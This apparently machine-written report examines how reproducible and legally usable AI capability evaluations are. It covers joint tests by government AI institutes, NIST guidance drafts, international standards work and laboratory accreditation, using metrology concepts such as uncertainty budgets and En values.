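The pilot report doesn't define its "±" values, but they match one standard error for a test of GSM8K's size, 1,319 questions. Doubling them gives expanded uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.2 points, so the En between the US and UK results is 1.6/√(1.0² + 1.2²), or 1.02, barely over the limit. But these uncertainties seem to include variation from the choice of questions, and the institutes used the same questions, so the true En is probably higher and some difference in procedure probably remained. That difference may be in the worked examples, since the US and Singapore teams used the same eight and the UK team apparently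 used others. Singapore gave no uncertainty, so nobody can calculate a real En for its result.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. Its score was 82.7 ± 0.3 out of 100. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3 ± 0.4. If "±" again means one standard error, En between the US and UK scores is 9.4. Each institute could repeat its own result to within a point, but the three scores had a standard deviation of 4.7.

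Sharing code is a good way to find bugs, but it makes the later agreement on GSM8K weaker evidence than agreement in a key comparison, because the teams already knew each other's results. They suggested registering the method in advance next time.

### Languages and agents

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated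 the Mandarin ones, using the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups.

The headline figures come from Singapore's runs alone, with one run per language, so they don't measure how well the institutes agree. In those runs, an AI judge and human markers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, and on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. A laboratory that relied on the AI judge could therefore report a Japanese score up to 19 percentage points away from the score from a laboratory that used human markers.

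The third exercise, held in July 2025 according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), tested AI agents. In one half, Singapore ran tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and institutes from other countries helped to mark the results. In the other half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking tasks. According to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, these three started with the same tools, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time.

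The three institutes divided up the variations, so the exercise tested how sensitive scores are to settings more than whether the institutes agreed. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on one benchmark by about 39%. (The report's detailed results attribute this sensitivity to Model E, but its list of key findings attributes it to Model F.)

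Faults in the test environment could easily cause disagreement between laboratories too. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that corrected the name without reporting it would have got a higher score than one that didn't, though both would appear to have run the same benchmark.

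### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a real reproducibility study. The Singapore and Korean institutes each built their own software to test the same three models. The models did office tasks such as scheduling a meeting without revealing confidential notes to outsiders. Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve, ten times per model. Both used the same marking criteria and the same AI model to play the user and mark the results.

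The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model met every criterion for doing the task correctly. Baek and colleagues report these percentages without uncertainties, so the last column gives uncertainties calculated with the usual formula for a percentage. These uncertainties cover only run-to-run variation.

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|
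| Singapore | A | 38.3% (23 of 60) | 41.7% (25 of 60) | 0.19 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% (35 of 60) | 35.0% (21 of 60) | 1.3 |
| Singapore | C | 50.0% (30 of 60) | 43.3% (26 of 60) | 0.37 |
| Korea | A | 71.4% (40 of 56) | 70.0% (42 of 60) | 0.08 |
| Korea | B | 74.5% (41 of 55) | 66.7% (40 of 60) | 0.47 |
| Korea | C | 65.4% (34 of 52) | 50.0% (30 of 60) | 0.83 |

Five of the six pairs agree. The exception is serious because Model B ranked first of the three models in Singapore's runs of those scenarios and last in Korea's. With six comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about 5% of the time. The formula treats all 60 runs as alike, although some scenarios were much harder than others. This overstates the run-to-run variation, so the true En values are somewhat higher.

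The check is lenient with so few runs. In the last row, a gap of 15 points counts as agreement. More than half of that gap arises because the institutes left unfinished runs out of the scores, and Singapore's software cut off eight of Model C's runs at a limit. If those eight runs counted as failures, Singapore's result would be 34 of 60, or 56.7%, and the gap would shrink to under 7 points. The limits weren't equivalent either, since Singapore allowed 60 steps and Korea 150 messages, and one step can produce several messages.

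The institutes also connected the simulated user differently. In Singapore's version it talked with the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to call it as a tool. Baek and colleagues kept such differences on purpose and conclude from the scores that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. The test probably still understates the problem, because both institutes used the same AI judge, and any systematic error in its marking would affect both scores without showing up as a disagreement.

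### Joint tests by the UK and US institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the NIST centre (CAISI) also test models together. UK AISI lists a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model from December 2024, when both institutes had different names. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier open model. In a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

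The assessment includes 95% confidence intervals, an improvement on most of the exercises above. But the institutes published one joint set of results, and calculating En requires two. Ten attempts would also be too few for a useful comparison. If one institute had recorded one success and the other four, En would be only about 0.8.

### Two pairs of scores for GPT-6 Astra

Outside government, different organisations often publish scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the set of 66 engineering and science tasks described earlier. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported 60%. Neither figure has a full uncertainty budget, so a real En cannot be calculated. Based on the earlier worked budget, an expanded uncertainty of 10 points for each figure is a plausible assumption.

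En is then 2.1/√(10² + 10²), or about 0.15, so the results easily agree. This conclusion hardly depends on the assumption, because they would still agree if each uncertainty were only 1.5 points. The gap is less than one and a half tasks out of 66.

GPT-6 Astra also has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize published both on 3 September 2026, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. With the same assumed uncertainties, En is 37.2/√(10² + 10²), or about 2.6. (An interval of 10 points either way makes little sense at 99.9%, but each uncertainty would have to exceed 26 points before the scores agreed.)

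In a proficiency test, an En of 2.6 would normally lead to a search for a mistake. Here, however, the two scores are values of different measurands. ARC Prize produced both and stated that the procedures differed. Its Standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models, and ARC Prize uses that score to compare them. The other scaffold uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context during a long task.

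A law that specified only "the score on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore allow a 37-point dispute that no laboratory could settle. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring models in the same way but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. For a legal threshold, the procedure would have to fix the prompts and settings too.

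An authority could run a proper proficiency test fairly cheaply by sending identical copies of an open-weight model to every laboratory. Participants could look up a well-known model's published score, so the authority might send a model that it had retrained slightly and never released. Each laboratory would submit its score and uncertainty before seeing the others'.

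## What NIST has produced since 2023

NIST would be the natural organiser of such a proficiency test in the United States. In other fields it calibrates instruments, sells certified reference materials and accredits laboratories. Its work on AI has so far been mostly voluntary guidance, along with some test programmes and evaluations of particular models.

### Three names for one centre

The NIST centre that tests advanced models began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) describes it as industry's main contact in the government for evaluating and securing commercial AI, especially capabilities that may threaten national security. That description includes no authority to approve a test or keep a model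 off the market. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan assigned NIST to lead the science of measuring AI.

President Trump signed an executive order in September 2026 that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The order doesn't cover statutes, so a law and its compliance guidance may use different words for the same technology, which would complicate NIST's efforts to get agreement on terms.

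### Vocabulary and risk

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before the centre existed. The framework helps organisations think about what could go wrong with an AI system, and it treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes the framework's definition of reliability, the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can easily apply this definition to a water pump because the buyer has specified the flow, pressure and years of service. Before anyone can apply it to an AI model, someone has to specify the required performance, the time and the conditions.

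NIST has continued to add terms, releasing a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them in November 2026, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). Agreed terms make it easier to notice when two laboratories are measuring different things.

### NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks

The most relevant guidance for capability tests is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and it divides an evaluation into three stages.

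In the first stage, evaluators define their objectives and choose benchmarks. They should state how they will use the measurements and which capability or other construct they want to assess, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Stating these is close to specifying a measurand. Smith also reports that, under the draft, benchmarks are most suitable for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less suitable for subjective tasks or those that involve people. Testing whether a model can find a hidden string on a server fits that description, but testing how well it can coach a novice through an attack does not.

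The second stage covers the protocol, running the test and fixing bugs. The Princeton comment lists the draft's four design principles as comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimization. Comparability can conflict with performance optimization, as in the earlier choice between using one scaffold for every model and tuning a scaffold to each. The draft leaves that choice to the evaluator.

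The draft also treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In the earlier check with a frozen model, ten attempts at each of 200 tasks gave a standard uncertainty of 0.7 points from run-to-run variation, and one attempt at each would give 2.2 points. A laboratory could reasonably claim to have followed the draft with either number, but a regulator might accept only results based on ten attempts.

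In the third stage, evaluators analyse and report the results. The draft draws here on NIST Technical Note 1900, the institute's guide to measurement uncertainty, and so connects AI testing with ordinary metrology. The draft names two sources of variation that add together: the choice of test items and the randomness in a model's answers. These are the first two of the seven sources of error listed earlier, and Keller and colleagues work out the statistics for them in NIST AI 800-3. The draft leaves evaluators to find out how much prompt format and task conditions matter.

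Evaluators should consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and should qualify their claims. The draft lists the release of transcripts (the full records of what a model did) as an emerging practice. A developer appealing a result would want these records.

NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of its January draft by late November 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) still linked to the draft in its best-practice document. Elsewhere, NIST lists as open questions how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations and what a report should contain.

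### What the commenters wanted

The Princeton researchers asked NIST to require repeated runs instead of leaving them optional for evaluators. They also wanted reports to cover how severe failures are, because an agent that returns an answer in the wrong format and one that deletes a company's database both get zero for the task. When the researchers had an AI model check transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service test, against a set of rules, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed. They therefore want NIST to make releasing transcripts a precondition for evaluating safety and compliance.

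Eighteen civil-society groups wrote a joint letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. The groups asked for explicit tests of discrimination and stricter standards in fields such as lending, hiring and health care.

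NFHA's trial also revealed two problems. A developer may withdraw the AI model that a laboratory uses as a grader, which breaks the test. Automated scoring can also miss invented answers and faulty prompts, which people found when they checked the trial's raw data by hand. Both problems would affect a hacking test as much as a housing test.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by a little-known group called the Box Commons, comes closest to the concerns of legal metrology. It asks NIST to address evaluations used for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. Guidance written for engineers studying a model may be too loose for an insurer setting a premium, and certainly for a court.

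NIST's response to the comments is hard to assess. The centre said in its announcement that it did not plan to publish them, although the public could still obtain them under disclosure rules, and there is no revised draft to compare with the original. Comments on NIST's proposal for an international testing standard, by contrast, become part of the public record. That approach would suit a legal test better, because developers and courts would want to know why the authority had rejected an objection.

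### The TEVV-Athlon framework

A second draft, NIST AI 200-2, is for organisations that want to assess an AI system for their own purposes. NIST announced it on 7 August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

Corporate Compliance Insights lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", a custom assessment in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For example, a hospital considering software that drafts doctors' letters might run an Event in which doctors use it for invented patients, count the errors with a Tool, and collect the evidence on accuracy in a Block.

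Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies to ask whether the assessment told them what they needed to know, rather than treat it as a way to show that a system has "passed TEVV". This is sensible advice for a hospital buying software, but a legal threshold requires every developer to face the same test. If two hospitals design their own assessments of the same product and get 80% and 65%, both figures may be correct, but neither shows whether the product meets a legal threshold of 75%.

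The basic terms are also still open to revision. NIST's first question for commenters is about the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026 the centre published a third draft, NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much more people can do with help from an AI model. It is closer than a benchmark score to what legislators worry about, such as whether a model could seriously help an attacker.

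Researchers usually measure uplift by randomly dividing people into two groups and giving only one group the model. Suppose 50 novices attempt a laboratory task with the model and 15 succeed, while 7 of another 50 succeed with only a search engine. The uplift is 30% − 14%, or 16 percentage points. Its standard uncertainty is √(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.14 × 0.86/50), or 8.1 points, and doubling that gives an expanded uncertainty of about 16 points. The true uplift could be anywhere between roughly zero and 32 points. Reducing the expanded uncertainty to 5 points would take about 530 people in each group.

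Recruiting more than 1,000 people takes time and money, and the model may be out of date before the study ends. The measured uplift also depends on the comparison group. It will probably be smaller if the novices without the new model can use last year's model than if they have only a search engine. As the free models available to the comparison group improve, the same new model would show less uplift, even though people using it could do as much as before. An authority that sets a threshold in terms of uplift would therefore have to fix the comparison group, the participants' skills and the time allowed, much as the Rockwell scale fixes the cone and the force.

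Benchmarks are much cheaper than uplift studies, so an authority might use uplift studies only occasionally, to check the benchmarks. If models that score higher on a hacking benchmark also give novices more help, the benchmark gains some of the construct validity that most benchmarks lack. A few studies with 50 people in each group would be too imprecise to establish this link unless the differences were large.

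### Zero drafts for the standards committees

NIST also tries to influence standards that other bodies write. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to prepare "zero drafts", proposed texts that committees can use as a starting point. AI testing was one of the first two topics. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) gives a detailed outline. NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 to help it write the first full text.

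After further comments, the text goes to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the international committee on AI standards. If both committees take it up, they will decide what happens to it through their usual consensus process. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that and will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. Starting from a full draft should save the committees time, but the final procedure may differ from the one NIST proposed.

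The outline defines testing narrowly, as determining measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Testing is one way to carry out an evaluation. A legal threshold would need testing in this narrow sense, but the proposed standard would not specify any test. NIST considers the methods too unsettled and wants an overarching framework to help organisations choose their own. Its initial list of terms to define includes validity, reliability and measurement error, but not measurand, uncertainty, calibration or traceability, though NIST may add others.

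NIST warns in the outline that some characteristics can't be evaluated with the rigour that high-assurance work requires, that test results often give likelihoods instead of definite answers, and that they apply only for a limited time. These limits don't rule out legal use. Breath analysers also have errors and need periodic re-verification, but the law can accommodate them because the size of the errors and the time between verifications have been quantified.

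### ARIA and the other test programmes

Some of NIST's work involves testing. In July 2024 it released Dioptra, free software that helps developers and users measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. The pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme was more ambitious. ARIA combines three kinds of test, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming has people try to misuse it, and field testing has people use it in realistic situations.

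Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe how an AI system performs. ARIA therefore arranges expert ratings and testers' feedback in a "measurement tree". A reader can look at one branch, such as misinformation, or at an overall score that combines all the branches.

The pilot report, NIST (2025), leaves it to future work to capture measurement uncertainty and carry it through the tree. Suppose an overall score is the average of two branches, each with a standard uncertainty of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard uncertainty of about 7 points. If the same testers rated both branches and were too lenient on both, the uncertainty could be as high as 10 points. A regulator would need to know which case applied before using the overall score. The gap does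 little harm for now because ARIA's plan stresses that ARIA is not a certification programme.

The AI Technology Evaluation, with its withheld datasets, is closer to a conventional measurement service. The NIST centre also tests named models, including o1 and Kimi K3, which it tested with its British counterpart. March slides by NIST (2026) list automated evaluations of general capabilities as part of this work. The evaluations produce numbers for real products, but they resemble a single laboratory's reports more than a public reference that other laboratories could use to check their own results.

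### Access for outside evaluators

By September 2026 leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, examines how to make sure the evaluators' results are useful. The distinction between access and evidence is important for legal use. For example, a police officer may have direct access to a driver, but a prosecution for exceeding the alcohol limit still depends on an approved analyser.

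Evaluators inside a company could do things that outsiders can't, such as watching engineers hash the weights or testing a model without its filters. But if they choose their own tasks and stop when their time runs out, a court would get little more than a well-informed opinion. To produce a test result, they would need a procedure fixed in advance, a stated uncertainty and a record that someone else could check. NIST AI 800-2 could help with the record and, to some extent, the uncertainty, but it doesn't fix a procedure.

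Access also matters, because even a good procedure is of limited use to a laboratory that can't tell which model it is testing. The companies' commitments and NIST's guidance would be more useful together if the companies let evaluators publish unfavorable results.

### Written guidance and measurement services

The table compares what metrologists normally rely on with the closest thing NIST offers for AI capability tests.

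| What metrologists rely on | NIST's closest equivalent | What a legal test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed vocabulary | AI Risk Management Framework, zero-draft outline | Settled definitions of the measurand and its uncertainty for each test |
| Written test procedure | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Fixed tasks, scaffold, number of attempts and elicitation effort |
| Certified reference material | Withheld datasets in the AI Technology Evaluation | A reference that other laboratories can use, for a dangerous capability |
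| Calibration service | None announced | Frozen models with certified scores |
| Accredited test | None announced | A fixed test and a body that checks whether laboratories run it competently |

Most of NIST's output on AI testing is voluntary guidance, and much is still in draft. Of the four guidance documents numbered 800-2, 800-3, 200-2 and 2400-801, only the statistical report, 800-3, appears to be final. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page it updated in September 2026, describes the institute's AI work as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices. The website's general menu lists calibration services, laboratory accreditation and standard reference materials for other fields.

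Voluntary guidance can become binding without a new law. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal procurement rules now require government contractors to implement. An agency could similarly require its AI vendors to supply test results obtained under NIST AI 800-2. This would improve matters by making vendors document their tests properly, but the agency still couldn't tell whether one vendor's score of 55% was equivalent to another's.

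Starting with documents is defensible, because nobody can certify a reference value before laboratories agree on a procedure. There is also demand for the documents. A January report by NIST (2026) lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where people have urgently called for AI standards, and *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, from the US government's Technology Modernization Fund, identifies the lack of standards and reliable evaluations as the problem the fund's NIST project should address. But NIST doesn't have to finish every document before it tries out a reference. It could have several laboratories run a frozen open-weight model on one hacking test, as outlined earlier, with the January draft as their only guidance. Large differences between the laboratories' results would show NIST which parts of the draft were too vague.

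## Standards committees, metrology institutes and accreditation outside NIST

A French breath analyser depends on OIML for model requirements, on metrology institutes to maintain the measurement standards behind the test gas, and on COFRAC to accredit the laboratory that tests it. Similar bodies outside NIST now work on AI, and the standards committees have published the most.

### The international committee

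ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Their subjects range from vocabulary to environmental sustainability. The ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI, is the most relevant to capability tests.

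Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (November 2025), explains how to apply an older series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers first list what could go wrong with a system, then choose tests for those risks. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications might worry that its training data include few older applicants, and add a test of the data. This is a sensible way to plan, but two laboratories that follow it may well choose different tests for the same model.

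Other parts are less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, Part 3, was still a draft in April 2026. *Red teaming*, Part 7, covers deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. It reached the new-project registration stage in April 2025 and was still there in March 2026.

Part 8, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, comes closest to the tests that a capability threshold would need. Its scope includes how to analyse and interpret the results. Singapore proposed it, and SC 42 considered it at a meeting there in April 2026, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* describes the aim as more reproducible and comparable results. By June a working group had prepared a draft, but it builds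 on the red-teaming text and ISO/IEC 23282, neither of which was finished.

ISO/IEC 23282 covers the evaluation of language systems. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it will include requirements for implementing the metrics it describes. That could prevent some disputes like the one over MMLU scores. But the standard also offers guidance on selecting an evaluation method, so laboratories could still choose different ones.

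### The European committee

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, an effect that SC 42's texts don't have on their own.

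The first of these standards is EN 18286, on quality management. ETUC reported that a draft failed to win enough votes from national members in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July and that the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October.

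EN 18286 changes little for capability tests, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". The standard concerns how a company governs, documents and maintains its AI systems. Even if the company's quality management is excellent, a customer who wants to know what those systems can do still needs a way to measure it.

Three more drafts went out for comment in May 2026: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026); CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose first part covers logging; and CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*.

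The draft on accuracy seems the most likely place for numerical limits, though it can hardly set one error limit for both hiring software and power stations. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text will contain requirements for accuracy and will not be specific to any sector. In February the draft was half of a document on accuracy and robustness. The committee has since made accuracy a separate part, prEN 18229-4, and DIN, Germany's standards body, opened its own project on that part on 4 August, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

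The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* also links JTC 21's standards to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. A precise accuracy standard for those systems would not specify how to test whether a general-purpose model can break into a network.

### Missing numbers

R 126 sets numerical limits of the kind a legal test needs, such as a limit on the uncertainty of the test gas. A comparable rule for a hacking test might limit the expanded uncertainty to 5 percentage points and require results from two laboratories to agree within 6 percentage points.

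The published scopes of the SC 42 and JTC 21 texts on testing and accuracy do not mention a limit of this kind. The contents list of ISO/IEC's final draft of Part 2 has headings for test coverage (how much of a system the tests reach) but none for measurement uncertainty or reproducibility. One of the texts could still contain such a limit, and work in progress is confidential.

The AI committees have mostly written general documents, comparable to OIML's D 31 on software. Requirements for capability tests may need to come from more specific standards. An equivalent of OIML's R 126 would cover one capability test and specify its tasks, scaffold, number of attempts and permissible error.

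### The International Network's best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose government institutes ran the joint tests described earlier, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can mark, and it covers the choice of test, elicitation, record-keeping and debugging.

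The guide leaves out much of what a law on dangerous capabilities would depend on. It excludes tests of AI agents, although the Network notes that many of the same practices apply to them, so it only partly covers a typical hacking test. It also excludes studies of human uplift, attempts to defeat safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step, get a score of 62% and have no guidance on whether that score is dangerous.

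The International Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final test. This prevents evaluators from fitting their prompts to the questions that determine the score, but it also makes the score less precise. With 200 questions and a true success rate of 55%, a final test on 50 of them has a standard uncertainty of 7 percentage points from the choice of questions, compared with 3.5 for all 200. The Network adds that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages.

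It also recommends version numbers that distinguish bug fixes from significant changes to a test's design. An authority could use the same distinction to decide when a test must be approved again.

The suggested check for a badly served model is to compare its results on two to five exploratory questions with the developer's reported scores and investigate large discrepancies. Even with five questions, a model that solves 60% of such questions has a standard uncertainty of about 22 percentage points, so the check would detect only a drastic fault. It could also introduce bias, because testers who look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer will tend to end up agreeing with it. Key comparisons avoid this bias by using blind reporting.

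The International Network asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, but sets no maximum.

### Metrology institutes

National metrology institutes could supply a reference with a certified value, which the standards committees can't. Paul Duncan, a scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, writes in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that the institutes are also independent of the companies they serve and already belong to an international system for comparing measurements.

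On 29 January 2026 NPL announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement, funded by the UK government. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax, with estimated dates of April 2026 to March 2030 (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The centre is to develop testing tools, research good practice and performance measures with a focus on highly capable AI, help companies validate assurance products, and share knowledge.

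NPL scheduled the official launch of its Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November 2026. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists aims that include methods for defining what a test measures and for quantifying uncertainty, two of the main gaps in capability testing. The programme included two talks on measurement protocols. Neither the contract notice nor the launch programme mentions a calibration service or a reference model.

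The centre's purpose is partly commercial, as NPL wants to bring AI assurance tools to market faster so that businesses can adopt AI with more confidence. That aim is closer to industrial metrology than to legal metrology, though a good method for measuring uncertainty would help both.

NPL's budget would limit a reference service for AI agents. The contract comes to about £2.6 million a year. The frozen-model check described earlier needs 2,000 attempts, so if one attempt at a long task cost $200 in computing, each check would cost $400,000. NPL could afford to certify one or two reference models on a cheaper test, but could hardly afford to certify a new one for every dangerous capability every year.

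BIPM's *NMI Directors' Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology* summarises talks from France's LNE and Germany's PTB at a meeting in October 2024. Agnès Delaborde of LNE discussed bias, uncertainty and the importance of certifying generative AI models, while Tobias Schäffter of PTB spoke about measures of data quality and reference data for AI.

Metrology institutes are well suited to producing reference data. Duncan suggests benchmark datasets built from calibrated measurements, which companies could use to test their AI. For example, an institute could scan plastic models of lungs containing lumps of known size and report each lump's diameter with an uncertainty. A hospital could then use the scans to check whether its AI software finds the lumps and measures them correctly. A hacking task has no such physical quantity to measure, so the institute would have to certify a procedure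 or a frozen model's score instead.

The work described here doesn't include a reference or calibration service for general-purpose models. BIPM's summary mentions none from LNE or PTB, though it is two years old and may be out of date. The trial suggested earlier for NIST, which uses a frozen open-weight model, would also suit these institutes.

### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025

A court would also want to know whether a particular laboratory could use a certified reference properly. Laboratories usually show that they can through accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors from a national accreditation body inspect the laboratory's records, question its staff and watch them work. Accreditation covers only the activities listed in its scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water can't claim accreditation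 for pesticides.

The table applies the main clauses to a hypothetical independent laboratory that runs 200 hacking tasks on a commercial model through an API and reports a result of 55% ± 10 points to a regulator.

| Clause | Requirement | What the laboratory could show today | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality (4.1) | Identify and control conflicts of interest | No financial ties to the developer | Pass |
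| Traceability (6.5) | Relate results to an appropriate reference | A widely used benchmark, but no certified reference model or accepted reference procedure | Fail |
| Validation of methods (7.2) | Show that the method suits its intended use | Correct grading and stable scores, but little evidence that the score predicts real attacks | Fail for a claim about danger |
| Handling of test items (7.4) | Identify what was tested without ambiguity | A model name and a date | Fail unless the developer supplies a hash or a fixed version |
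| Technical records (7.5) | Keep enough detail to repeat the test | Code, settings and full transcripts | Pass |
| Measurement uncertainty (7.6) | Identify and evaluate the sources of uncertainty | A budget for questions, grader, prompts and scaffold | Pass if elicitation is part of the definition |
| Validity of results (7.7) | Monitor performance, and compare with other laboratories where possible | Repeat runs, but no proficiency test to join | Partial pass |

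The failure on traceability can be fixed, though it looks the worst. When traceability to SI units isn't technically possible, the standard allows traceability to certified values of reference materials from a competent producer, or to results from a specified method or consensus standard. That method or consensus standard must be clearly described, accepted as fit for its purpose and supported by suitable comparisons. The Rockwell scale works in much the same way. If several laboratories agreed on one hacking procedure and compared their results on a frozen model, an assessor could reasonably accept the procedure as the reference.

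Validation is harder to fix, because the standard requires a method to suit its intended use. A laboratory can show fairly easily that its method counts solved tasks correctly, but it would need evidence of construct validity to show that the count indicates how much a model would help an attacker.

The laboratory could avoid the problem by applying for a narrower scope. Accreditation for "the share of tasks solved under version 3 of this procedure" would show that the staff, software and records were sound. The regulator or legislature would still have to justify the connection between that share and danger. This division of labour is proper and also applies to breath testing, but a developer or journalist might easily read "accredited hacking test" as a stronger claim than the accreditation supports.

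ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't exclude a developer's own laboratory, provided the laboratory can act impartially. For a legal test, the authority should probably add a stricter rule.

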